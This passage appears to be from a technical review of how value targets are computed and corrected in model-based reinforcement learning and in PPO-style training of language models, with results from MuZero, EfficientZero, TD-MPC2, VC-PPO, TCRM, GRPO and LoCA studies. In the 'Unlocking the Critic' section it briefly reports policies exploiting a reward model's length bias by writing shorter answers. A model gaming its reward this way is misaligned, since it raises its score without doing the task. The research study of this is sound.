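Suppose an agent once went from state A through B and C to D without earning any reward, and its search at the time gave D a value of 2. At γ = 0.9, the three-step target for A is 0.729 × 2, or about 1.5. The agent has since improved, and D is now worth 6 to it. It would still go from A to B, but from B it would now head for a reward it used to miss, so B is worth 8 and A is worth 7.2.

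| Target for A | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Stored target | 1.5 |
| Three logged rewards and a new estimate for D | 4.4 |
| One logged reward and a new estimate for B | 7.2 |

The stored target is wrong because the estimate for D is out of date and because the agent would no longer make the moves from B to D. A new estimate for D fixes only the first problem. To fix the second, the target has to stop at B, where the current policy would choose a different move from the one in the old game. The logged rewards remain correct unless someone changes the reward.

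Stopping early makes the target depend more on the agent's own estimates. If the value head wrongly output 12 for B, the one-step target would be 10.8, while the three-step target would stay at 4.4.

### New estimates for old games

MuZero Reanalyse corrects out-of-date estimates during training by searching stored positions again with the agent's latest network. In the version Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, the new search supplies the policy target in 80% of updates. The value target combines the next five logged rewards, which are unchanged, with a new estimate of the state's value five steps later, made by a recent copy of the value head.

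EfficientZero's off-policy correction also removes some of the old moves from the value target, since the agent may no longer make them. The target adds up discounted logged rewards over a few steps, then adds the discounted average value from a new search with the current network. The number of logged rewards starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent played the game, down to a minimum of 1. The discount is about 0.988 per step, so the search value has a weight of 94% in a five-step target and 98% in a two-step target. Shortening the target therefore barely changes how much it relies on the estimated value.

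Ye and colleagues checked these targets in the video game Up'n Down. They trained an agent for 100,000 steps and collected games at five stages of training. They then used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the true values under the final agent and measured how far the targets were from those estimates.

| Stage at which the agent played the games | Average error without correction | With correction |
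| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 steps | 0.657 | 0.569 |
| 40,000 steps | 0.697 | 0.552 |
| 60,000 steps | 0.628 | 0.537 |
| 80,000 steps | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.441 | 0.397 |

The correction lowered the error at every stage, by 10% to 21%. Most of the error remained, and much of it can't be due to old data, because even the newest games had an error of 0.441 before correction. The error for the oldest games was about 0.22 higher, and the correction reduced it by 0.09. These figures come from a single game.

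The new searches double the computation for reanalysis, which is already the slowest part of EfficientZero. Training doesn't slow down, because the searches run in parallel on separate workers.

Shortening the targets takes less compute than running a new search, and it seems to provide most of the correction's benefit. Ye and colleagues removed each part in turn in eight games. When they kept the new search but always used five logged rewards, the Qbert score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 and the Up'n Down score from 10,238 to 4,772. When they kept the shorter targets but replaced the search value with the value head's output, the scores were 14,738 and 9,926. The search mattered more in three of the eight games, including Pong and Seaquest.

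### Targets without logged rewards

In EfficientZero V2, Wang and colleagues compute the value targets for most old data without the logged rewards. The agent searches from the stored state and uses the average score of all the simulated paths as the value target. Each score combines predicted rewards with a final output of the value head. This adds no computation, because the agent already runs the same search to refresh its policy target. The reward module also contributes directly to the value targets for old data, which it doesn't do in MuZero Reanalyse.

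A search value is only as accurate as the model used to compute it, so V2 uses a *mixed value target*. For the first 40,000 training steps, it uses an ordinary n-step target with logged rewards. After that, it keeps this target for the newest 20,000 steps of experience and uses the search value for the rest.

Wang and colleagues compared the mixed target with n-step targets and with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which averages over targets of different lengths much as the λ-return does. The first two rows of the table are averages over seven simulated robot tasks.

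| Tasks | Mixed target | n-step target | GAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots, from measurements | 749 | 595 | 567 |
| Robots, from images | 640 | 556 | 590 |
| Asterix | 61,810 | 26,023 | 22,817 |
| Up'n Down | 15,224 | 13,726 | 16,255 |
| Qbert | 16,058 | 9,463 | 7,807 |

The mixed target beat the n-step target on score in 15 of the 17 comparisons, but the scores don't show whether the values became more accurate.

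Wang and colleagues also derived a bound on the error of the search value. The bound adds up the errors of the transition model, the reward module and the value head, and shrinks as the number of simulations grows. It holds only if the errors in different simulations are independent. If the value head's output is 1 too high in every state, each simulated path ends with the same overestimate, and averaging 32 paths doesn't reduce it.

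*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* uses no logged rewards in its value targets. Its agent, BMPC, uses TD-MPC2's world model and computes a one-step target r̂ + γV̂(s′) at every update. The current policy network picks the action, and the model predicts the reward and the next state. Longer targets worked less well, probably because the model trains on short sequences and its errors build up over longer ones. As in Dreamer 4, the environment's rewards affect the value head only through the reward module.

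### Errors that a new search keeps or enlarges

These recomputed targets contain no rewards that the agent hadn't already seen. A new search can correct the value head where the model is more accurate, but only within the search depth.

In the corridor of 1,000 states, the value head wrongly outputs 10 for the last state. Suppose the agent recomputes the value of the state 20 steps before the end with a five-step search at γ = 0.99. The search finds no reward and stops 15 steps before the end, where the value head outputs 8.6. Discounting this by five steps gives 8.2, the same as the old value. A search that starts near the end could continue past the last state and find that nothing follows, and later rounds of training would carry this correction back along the corridor. But if the data contain no step out of the last state, the model has not learned what happens there, and the error will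 remain however many times the agent recomputes the values.

A search can also enlarge errors, because it favours actions that score highly and some actions score highly by mistake. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the value head's outputs for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The outputs are right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 6.5. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule:

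max Q(s, a) ≤ E[ max ( Q(s, a) + ε ) ]

where both maxima are over the actions and ε is an error that averages zero for each action. If the agent trains on the highest output, the overestimate becomes part of the target for the state before. If the same thing happens at every step, then at γ = 0.9 the values end up about 14 too high. MuZero and EfficientZero average over all their simulations, which weakens this effect. It doesn't remove it, because the search spends more simulations on the actions that score highly.

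### How planning inflates values in simulated robots

Search can also inflate values when its results never become value targets. In TD-MPC2, the planner gathers the data but the critic estimates what the policy network would earn. Lin and colleagues blame this mismatch for the overestimates of up to 2,159% that they measured on four tasks. They also argue that the overestimates compound, because inflated values make the policy network worse, which widens the gap between its actions and the planner's, so even less of the data covers what the policy network would do. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the performance gap that grows with the previous round's value error, but they acknowledge that the limit is very loose. At γ = 0.99 and with three-step plans, it multiplies the previous error by about 13,000, so it allows for a growing gap but doesn't show that one must occur.

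Lin and colleagues' remedy, TD-M(PC)², adds a term to the policy network's loss that favours actions the planner has taken. It changes fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code and needs no extra computation. It brought the value estimates much closer to the measured returns on all four tasks, and it more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. A version in which the policy network only imitated past actions, without trying to maximise value, did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. The method computes targets from actions close to those whose rewards are already in the data, and it adds no new rewards.

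BMPC's policy network also imitates the planner. The paper infers that TD-MPC2's values are poor because its planner and policy network differ, by a little for a walking robot but by a lot for running humanoids and dogs. One experiment supports this explanation: using the imitating network only to guide TD-MPC2's planner brought no improvement, but learning the values of that network did. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a high score, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000.

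Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of planning more directly. They took MR.Q, an agent that learns a model of the environment only to obtain useful features and acts without planning, and let TD-MPC2's planner choose MR.Q's actions. This lowered the score in 16 of 17 tasks, even though MR.Q's model predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17. In TD-MPC2 itself, planning raised the score in 12 tasks.

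The values seem to explain the difference. Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns of the policy that chose the actions, whereas Lin and colleagues had compared them with the returns of the policy network. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every task. The planner helped only in the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot and had the smallest overestimate.

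Planning further ahead lets predicted rewards replace more of the value estimate, but good long plans are hard to find. Chang and colleagues describe a chain in which, at each step, one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model, a planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a way through three steps, but only a one in ten million chance for ten steps. Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead and rely on the value head for the rest.

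Chang and colleagues' own agent, MRS.Q, trains ten critics and uses their lowest output, both in the value targets and at the end of each plan. An action therefore scores highly only if all ten outputs are high. The table compares average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to those of TD3, a standard agent without a model, and the other scores are in thousands of points.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoids without hands | Humanoids with hands |
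| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With two critics instead of ten, MRS.Q's scores fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on humanoids with hands, while 20 critics gave little improvement over ten. Chang and colleagues doubt that imitating the planner is a good remedy, because the planner's choices change much faster during training than the policy network's. BMPC's result on DeepMind Control shows that imitation can still work well.

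Taking the minimum removes errors on which the critics disagree, but all ten learn from the same targets, so they could all overrate the same state. It may also make values too low. *Dream-MPC* uses disagreement more mildly, subtracting a small penalty from a plan's score when the critics' outputs for that plan vary a lot. The penalty affects only the choice of plan, not the value targets.

The agents in these experiments plan when they act, but the experiments don't test targets computed by a new search. Chang and colleagues say such targets would take a prohibitive amount of computation, since every sample in a batch of 256 would need its own search. Whether the computation is prohibitive depends on the planner. TD-MPC2's planner predicts 9,216 internal states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2's search needs only 32, so it can run on every sample.

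### Bringing observed rewards back in

Two other remedies use real rewards from the environment. The first is DreamerV3's extra loss on stored experience. From each state in a stored sequence, the agent imagines a continuation under its current policy and uses the return as an up-to-date value estimate. It then combines these estimates with the logged rewards to compute λ-returns for the stored sequence. The logged actions are still old, so these targets can include mistakes that the current policy would avoid. This may be one reason the loss has a low weight.

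The second remedy compares the critic with new episodes. Dorka and colleagues' method, Adaptively Calibrated Critics (ACC), gives the agent a single number, β, that raises or lowers all its value targets. After an episode ends, and at least 1,000 steps after the last adjustment, the agent compares its estimates for about 5,000 recent state-action pairs with the returns G that followed:

β_new = β_old + α Σ [ G − Q̂(s, a) ]

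The step size α determines how quickly β changes. If the estimates were too high on balance, β falls, which lowers the next targets. The critic still trains on bootstrapped targets, so the noise in individual returns affects it only through slow changes in β.

Dorka and colleagues applied this to an agent with five critic networks, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. To avoid overestimation, the agent leaves the highest predictions out of its targets, and β determines how many. The value error, averaged over six simulated robot tasks, was lower than with any of the three fixed settings they tried. The best amount of correction differed between tasks and seemed to change during training, which a fixed setting can't allow for. The extra computation is minimal because the agent collects these episodes anyway.

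ACC uses new rewards, but it condenses them into one number, β, for the whole task. If half of the estimates are 10 too high and the other half are 10 too low, the errors cancel and β stays the same. If the agent overrates a single state, β changes little, and any change also lowers values that were correct. ACC can therefore correct general overestimation, but it can't remove a foreign goal.

### How often agents recompute

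| Agent | What it recomputes | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero Reanalyse | Policy targets, by search | For 80% of updates |
| EfficientZero | Policy and value targets, by search | For 99% and 100% of the training data |
| BMPC | Value targets, with a one-step model prediction | At every update |
| BMPC | Policy targets, by planning | For about 0.8% of the training data |
| ACC | One correction for all value targets | At most every 1,000 steps |

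EfficientZero's searches use an older copy of the network, which the agent replaces with the latest version every 200 training steps, or every 400 in V2. This keeps the targets from shifting at every update.

BMPC needs little replanning because it stores the results for later updates. Every tenth update, it replans for 20 of the 256 samples in the batch and puts the new policy targets back into its memory. EfficientZero uses each new target once and then discards it. The *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* paper compared replanning every 10, 40 or 80 updates with never replanning. The interval made a considerable difference, but the gains shrank as it got shorter, and intervals below 10 took much more computation without significant improvement. At an interval of 10, replanning lengthened training by 10% to 20%.

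That test covers only policy targets, so it doesn't show how often an agent should recompute its values. Dorka and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They increased the number of critic updates per step of experience from one to as many as four. With bootstrapping, more updates make the targets change faster, which gives errors more chance to build up. Two standard agents improved on some tasks and got worse on others, while the agent with ACC improved on all of them. This suggests that frequent updates are safer when the agent also keeps comparing its values with new returns.

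## How are values tied to a reward model when training language models?

A language model usually trains on answers it has just written, unlike agents that replay old games, so complete returns for its current policy are readily available. The returns are also simple, because the model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and typically receives a single reward at the end. This reward comes from either a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, or a checker, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Designers usually apply no discount, so the true value after any token is the expected reward for the finished answer.

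In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, a separate value model estimates this expected score at every token. PPO makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how far each update can go. The estimate is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where sₜ is the text before token t, and r is zero except at the last token. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus V̂(sₜ). The value model's own target is usually Âₜ + V̂(sₜ), which is a λ-return.

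### Why a reward model is a poor starting point

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied why PPO fails on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores on maths problems fell. The researchers blamed two common practices: copying the value model's initial weights from a reward model, and setting λ to 0.95.

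Copying the reward model's weights into the value model biases training towards early tokens, though copying them seems natural because both models read a text and output a score. A reward model trains only on the scores of finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores the shorter they are. Used as a value model, it therefore outputs values that rise from token to token even when the answer isn't getting any better. At λ = 0.95, a rise of 0.01 per token adds 0.20 to the advantage of a token early in a long answer, but only 0.08 ten tokens before the end. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias makes the answers shrink.

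Setting λ to 0.95 makes the bias hard to correct. In the value target for an earlier token, the final reward has a weight of λ raised to the power of its distance from that token. This weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000. The rest of the target comes from the value model's own estimates, which started out biased.

### Complete returns for the value model

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, has two remedies. Before PPO starts, they train the value model on the complete returns of answers generated by a fixed policy. During PPO, they use λ = 1 for the value model, so that the target at every token is the final reward, but keep λ at 0.95 for the policy, whose updates are more sensitive to noise.

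They argue that using two different λs adds no bias to the policy's updates. This is true of the value that PPO subtracts at the current token. But at λ = 0.95, the advantage also contains value estimates for later tokens, and errors in those estimates do bias the update, as Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*.

The table shows the AIME scores of a 32-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students. GRPO is a method that does not use a value model.

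| Method | AIME score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for a version without separate λs. This may be the version with λ = 1 for both models, since the two also have the same score on a question-answering test, although their scores on programming problems differ slightly (9.9% and 8.4%). If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not what happens when the value model also has a lower λ. The score also depended on the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of PPO, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO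 38.9%.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined both remedies with five other changes and removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60% on AIME, compared with 5% for plain PPO and 50% for DAPO, a strong method without a value model. Removing value pretraining lowered the score to 11%. Removing the separate λs let the reward fade from the value targets again and lowered the score to 33%. Removing any one of the other changes lowered it by at most 15 points.

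One of those changes adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, a 10,000-token answer has a λ of 0.998, so each advantage mainly reflects the next 500 tokens or so. The final reward has a weight of about two in a billion in the first token's advantage. VAPO ties the value model directly to rewards, but early in a long answer the policy learns almost entirely from changes in the value model's estimates, so errors in those estimates can still steer the policy.

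### One network for reward and value

VC-PPO corrects the value model after copying it from the reward model. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) instead trains the reward model so that its output at every token estimates the final score. This method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), needs no extra network or labels.

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss,

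−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score at the last token and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss ignores the outputs at all earlier tokens. TCRM adds two losses that train them. If r₀, r₁, …, r_K are the outputs along one answer and r_K is the final score, the losses are

Lookahead: Σ ( rₖ − sg[ r_K ] )²

Smoothness: Σ ( rₖ − sg[ rₖ₊₁ ] )²

where both sums run over every token except the last. Suppose the outputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, followed by a final score of 1. The lookahead loss pulls all three towards 1. The smoothness loss pulls the 0.2 towards 0.5, the 0.5 towards 0.1 and the 0.1 towards 1.

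The lookahead loss has the form of a Monte Carlo loss, with the model's final score as the return. The smoothness loss has the form of a one-step bootstrapped loss with no discount and no reward before the end. Nikulkov proves that both losses have the same ideal solution, which is the average final score over all the ways the answer might continue. In the main experiments, the weights are 0.01 for the lookahead loss and 0.1 for the smoothness loss.

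Because of the stop-gradients, only the preference loss trains the final score directly, and the earlier outputs move towards that score, much as values move towards rewards in Farquhar and colleagues' direct loss. Without a stop-gradient, the smoothness loss would also pull each output towards the one before it. If the previous output was 0 and the expected next one was 1, the output between them would settle at 0.5 when it should be 1.

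The anchor can still shift, because one network produces all the outputs. With the lookahead loss alone, raising its weight to 1 cut the accuracy of the final scores from 92.6% to 72.8%, even with the stop-gradient. In the published figures, accuracy at a weight of 0.1 was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it, although Nikulkov writes that accuracy falls faster without it. The earlier outputs were also closer to the final score without the stop-gradient, as expected when both can move.

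Nikulkov tested the earlier outputs by measuring how often a model scored the preferred answer higher after reading only the first half of each answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base model | Half answers, ordinary | Half answers, TCRM | Full answers, ordinary | Full answers, TCRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
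| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

TCRM kept accuracy on full answers and greatly improved it on half answers, except in the smallest model shown. Its outputs were also easier to interpret. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 instead of an 8, TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, while an ordinary reward model's scores were too noisy to show where the mistake was.

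In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also train a reward model on unfinished answers, but to improve its final scores. They tie neighbouring outputs together more strongly when the next token was likely, because an expected token adds little information. With 40,000 training examples, this method raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 73.0% to 75.8%.

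### TCRM as the value model in PPO

Nikulkov tried three ways of using TCRM as PPO's value model: starting from TCRM and training as usual, keeping it frozen, and adding a small trainable LoRA adapter. In all three, TCRM also supplied the final reward. The first option still needs a full separate value model. The table compares the resource requirements of the other two with those of ordinary PPO.

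| Value model | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, separate | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

Both options cut peak memory by 27%, but only the frozen version saved time (19%). A different reward model gave similar scores to the answers from all the versions. Nikulkov also used a language model to compare answers to 1,000 prompts, but only for the version with the adapter. It picked TCRM's answer in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3%, with no clear winner in the rest.

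An ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while TCRM was accurate from the start. Holding the policy fixed for 25 steps while the ordinary value model became accurate gave worse results, because the policy learned nothing from the data in those steps.

The frozen value model works even though the expected score changes as the policy changes, because Nikulkov used λ = 1. With this setting, the value model only supplies a number to subtract from the final reward. An inaccurate number adds noise, but it doesn't push the policy towards wrong answers on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a frozen TCRM would be accurate enough for a method like VAPO, in which the policy relies on later value estimates. The answers were also short, at no more than 1,024 tokens.

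Nikulkov then checked how close TCRM's outputs were to true expected scores. Early in an answer, TCRM underestimated answers that people preferred and overestimated those they rejected. Even a perfect estimate would show this pattern, because the first few tokens aren't enough to predict how good the answer will be. The correlation between the current output and the final score minus that output is clearer evidence of error. It was positive, meaning that when an output was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so TCRM was not making full use of the text so far. The gap between the output and the final score shrank over the course of the answer but didn't disappear, partly because the score often jumped when the answer ended.

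### Training without a value model

A designer can also remove the value model and compare sampled returns. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in answer i the advantage

Âᵢ = ( rᵢ − r̄ ) / σᵣ

where r̄ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each token in a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each token in a wrong answer −0.58. No learned value can come apart from the reward, because there isn't one.

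GRPO needs several answers per prompt, so with a fixed total number of answers it covers fewer prompts. It also gives every part of an answer the same credit, so a mistaken detour in a correct answer gets as much as the step that solved the problem. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

*VinePPO* (2024) restores credit for individual steps without a value model. The language model writes several new continuations from each chosen point in an answer, and their average reward serves as the value at that point. The paper reports that PPO's value model was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps, and that VinePPO consistently outperformed PPO on several mathematical tasks.

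The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. Sampling K continuations from each of L points requires K × L continuations per answer. An answer with 20 steps and 8 continuations per step would need 160, and if half of the continuations succeed, each estimate would still typically be off by about 0.18. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the estimates are unbiased only under the conditions in which the continuations were sampled. Feeding the partial text back into the model may not reproduce its state exactly.

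### Are value models coming back?

After DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, most open-source developers stopped using value models. Several papers from 2026 use them again, usually training them to predict complete returns.

Qi and colleagues found that the choice of value target affects training stability. With λ = 0.99 for both the policy and the value model, the value model soon explained almost all the variation in its targets, but the policy's training remained unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they contained the value model's own earlier outputs. When they switched the value target to the final reward, the value model explained less of the variation, but training became more stable. Measuring the fit to bootstrapped targets has the same weakness as measuring the Bellman residual.

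They also limit the value model's output to the range of possible rewards. If an answer can score only 0 or 1, the expected score can't be 1.4, but an ordinary value model can still output 1.4. Their full method generates one answer per prompt and did as well as or better than a group method that generates 16 per prompt, given the same total number of answers. This comparison leaves out the computation and memory that the value model needs.

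Writing one answer per prompt is especially useful for agents that use tools, because some attempts take much longer than others and a group has to wait for its slowest attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, SAO, which helped train the open model GLM-5.2. SAO pretrains the value model on a large amount of data, uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and updates it twice for every policy update. In tests with a smaller model, SAO scored 29.8% on a set of real software problems, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. On AIME problems, SAO scored 97.3%, compared with 93.5% for the improved GRPO.

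Much may depend on the value model's pretraining. *Li2SAO* (2026) reports that SAO's pretrained value model is not public, and that a reproduction without it did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on tasks with many turns. Li2SAO therefore uses group comparisons until its value model has learned enough. Using a larger value model may not solve the problem. In experiments in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), ordinary value models did not improve reliably with size, while one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score was more accurate.

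Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They explain the results with a formula for how closely an update based on B answers points in the best direction:

similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

c measures how well the average update points in that direction, and ν measures the noise. More answers reduce the effect of noise but can't raise the similarity above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 answers, PPO's similarity is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20. With 1,600 answers, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.89. PPO can't exceed 0.8 because more data doesn't remove the bias from relying on an imperfect value model.

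The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On maths problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 or 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. At these larger sizes, GRPO beat PPO when the policy relied heavily on value estimates, and only matched it when the policy relied on them less. For agents using a computer terminal, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

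The computation required also changed with batch size. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The value model is therefore worth the extra computation mainly when answers are scarce or take a lot of resources to produce. These terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the value models also had access to the hidden tests that determined the reward.

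### Letting the value model replace the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and used a value model as the reward. They first trained it on about 560,000 answers marked by a checker, then froze it and trained the policy on its scores without the checker.

With the value model's raw scores as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, the value model gave longer ones lower scores. This bias did little harm while the checker supplied the reward, but now the policy could raise its score by writing less.

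Li and colleagues corrected the scores for length and converted them to 0 or 1, so that raising a score further above the threshold earned no extra reward. The corrected reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of 512 sampled answers. After 300 steps, the policy's average score on four tests was 41.1%, close to the 41.8% of a policy trained with the checker. When they corrected for length but kept the continuous scores, the policy at first did better than the one trained with the checker, then lost its lead as it exploited the remaining bias.

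The value model was also unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of answers finished, and 21% of the answers the value model counted as successes were correct. Training under this limit lowered validation accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

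## If the reward is changed, do the values and the behaviour follow?

The published experiments closest to the reward edit test use a set-up called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*. These experiments change the reward that the environment gives, not the reward module.

### How the LoCA test works

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching them. In phase 1, the reward is 4 for T1 and 2 for T2, and the agent trains from starting points all over the environment. In phase 2, the reward for T1 drops to 1, and every training episode starts inside a zone around T1 that the agent can't leave. The agent therefore experiences the new reward but not the rest of the environment. The test is whether it heads for T2 when it starts outside the zone.

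Changing T1's reward alone changes the best action almost everywhere in one of the test environments, a grid of 25 by 4 cells with γ = 0.97. In phase 1, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. At this discount, the larger reward is worth more unless it is at least 23 steps further away, so the agent should head for T1 from nearly every cell. When T1's reward drops to 1, T2's is twice as large, so the agent should head for T2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

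An agent with a good model already knows the way to both goals, so it only has to recompute its values with the new reward and doesn't need to revisit those cells. Neuroscientists use similar experiments to find out whether people and rodents plan with a model of their surroundings.

### MuZero adapts only in part

The original test has a third phase, in which the agent trains everywhere with the new reward. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the *LoCA regret*, the number of training steps in this phase weighted by the share of test episodes in which the agent fails to reach T2 in time. An agent that has fully adapted by the end of phase 2 has a regret of 0.

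MuZero was tested on a version of Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. T1 is at the top, and the car reaches T2 by almost stopping at the bottom of the valley. MuZero's best regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model. With other settings, MuZero's regret was as high as 6,120. Doubling the number of simulations per move to 100 made little difference.

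*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation. In phase 2, MuZero runs new searches only near T1, so its targets for all other states still use stored search values that reflect the old reward of 4. Recomputing the search values, as EfficientZero does, would help, but the old games that ended at T1 would still contain a logged reward of 4.

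### Three similar planners, only one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues also argued that regret is hard to interpret, because in phase 3 an agent can relearn from new experience. They instead compared the agent's average return in phase 2 with the best possible return. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both phases.

The first tests used three planners that store their models and values in tables. At each step, a planner uses its model to update the value of one state.

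| Model predicts | State that the planner updates | Adapts in phase 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

All three did about equally well in phase 1. The planner that updates only the value of its current state can't correct any values outside the T1 zone, because it never leaves the zone. The two-step planner's problem is its model, which predicts the next two rewards and the state that follows from a state and only the first action. Its predictions therefore depend on how the agent chose the second action in phase 1, and outside the zone they are still predictions for an agent heading for T1.

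Both planners scored lower in phase 2 than Sarsa(λ), which didn't adapt either. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The old high values may have still led them towards the T1 zone, while the corrected values inside it kept them from entering. A partial update can therefore be worse than no update.

Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that predicting several steps at once can make adaptation worse. They compared the regret of planners that learned the second task from scratch with that of planners that had first gone through phases 1 and 2.

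| Model predicts | Regret from scratch (thousands of steps) | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Two steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Five steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The five-step model learned fastest from scratch but gained nothing from its earlier training. EfficientZero's value prefix also covers several rewards, but it should avoid this problem because it is predicted for a specific sequence of actions and doesn't depend on an assumption about what the agent will do.

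### When the reward module doesn't learn the change

Wan and colleagues then tested two agents with neural networks. DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3, trains its value head on imagined trajectories. PlaNet has no value head and chooses actions by comparing the predicted rewards of many action sequences. Both agents had to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets using only camera images, and neither adapted in phase 2.

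To find out why, Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that DreamerV2's reward module predicted for each position of the arm. When the agent kept all its earlier experience, the module continued to overestimate the reward at T1. In a later, similar experiment, the prediction was about 2.5, halfway between the old reward and the new one. When the researchers cleared the agent's memory at the start of each phase and refilled it with random episodes, the module predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions everywhere else were completely wrong, including at T2, where it no longer predicted the correct reward of 2.

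PlaNet's maps looked similar. In both agents the reward module itself was wrong, so these failures don't show that a value head does not follow a correct reward module.

From these experiments, Wan and colleagues identified four failure modes:

1. The agent updates values only for its current state.
2. The model's predictions assume the policy that the agent followed during training.
3. A large memory mixes outdated rewards with new ones.
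4. With a small memory, a neural network forgets what it learned about states that the agent no longer visits.

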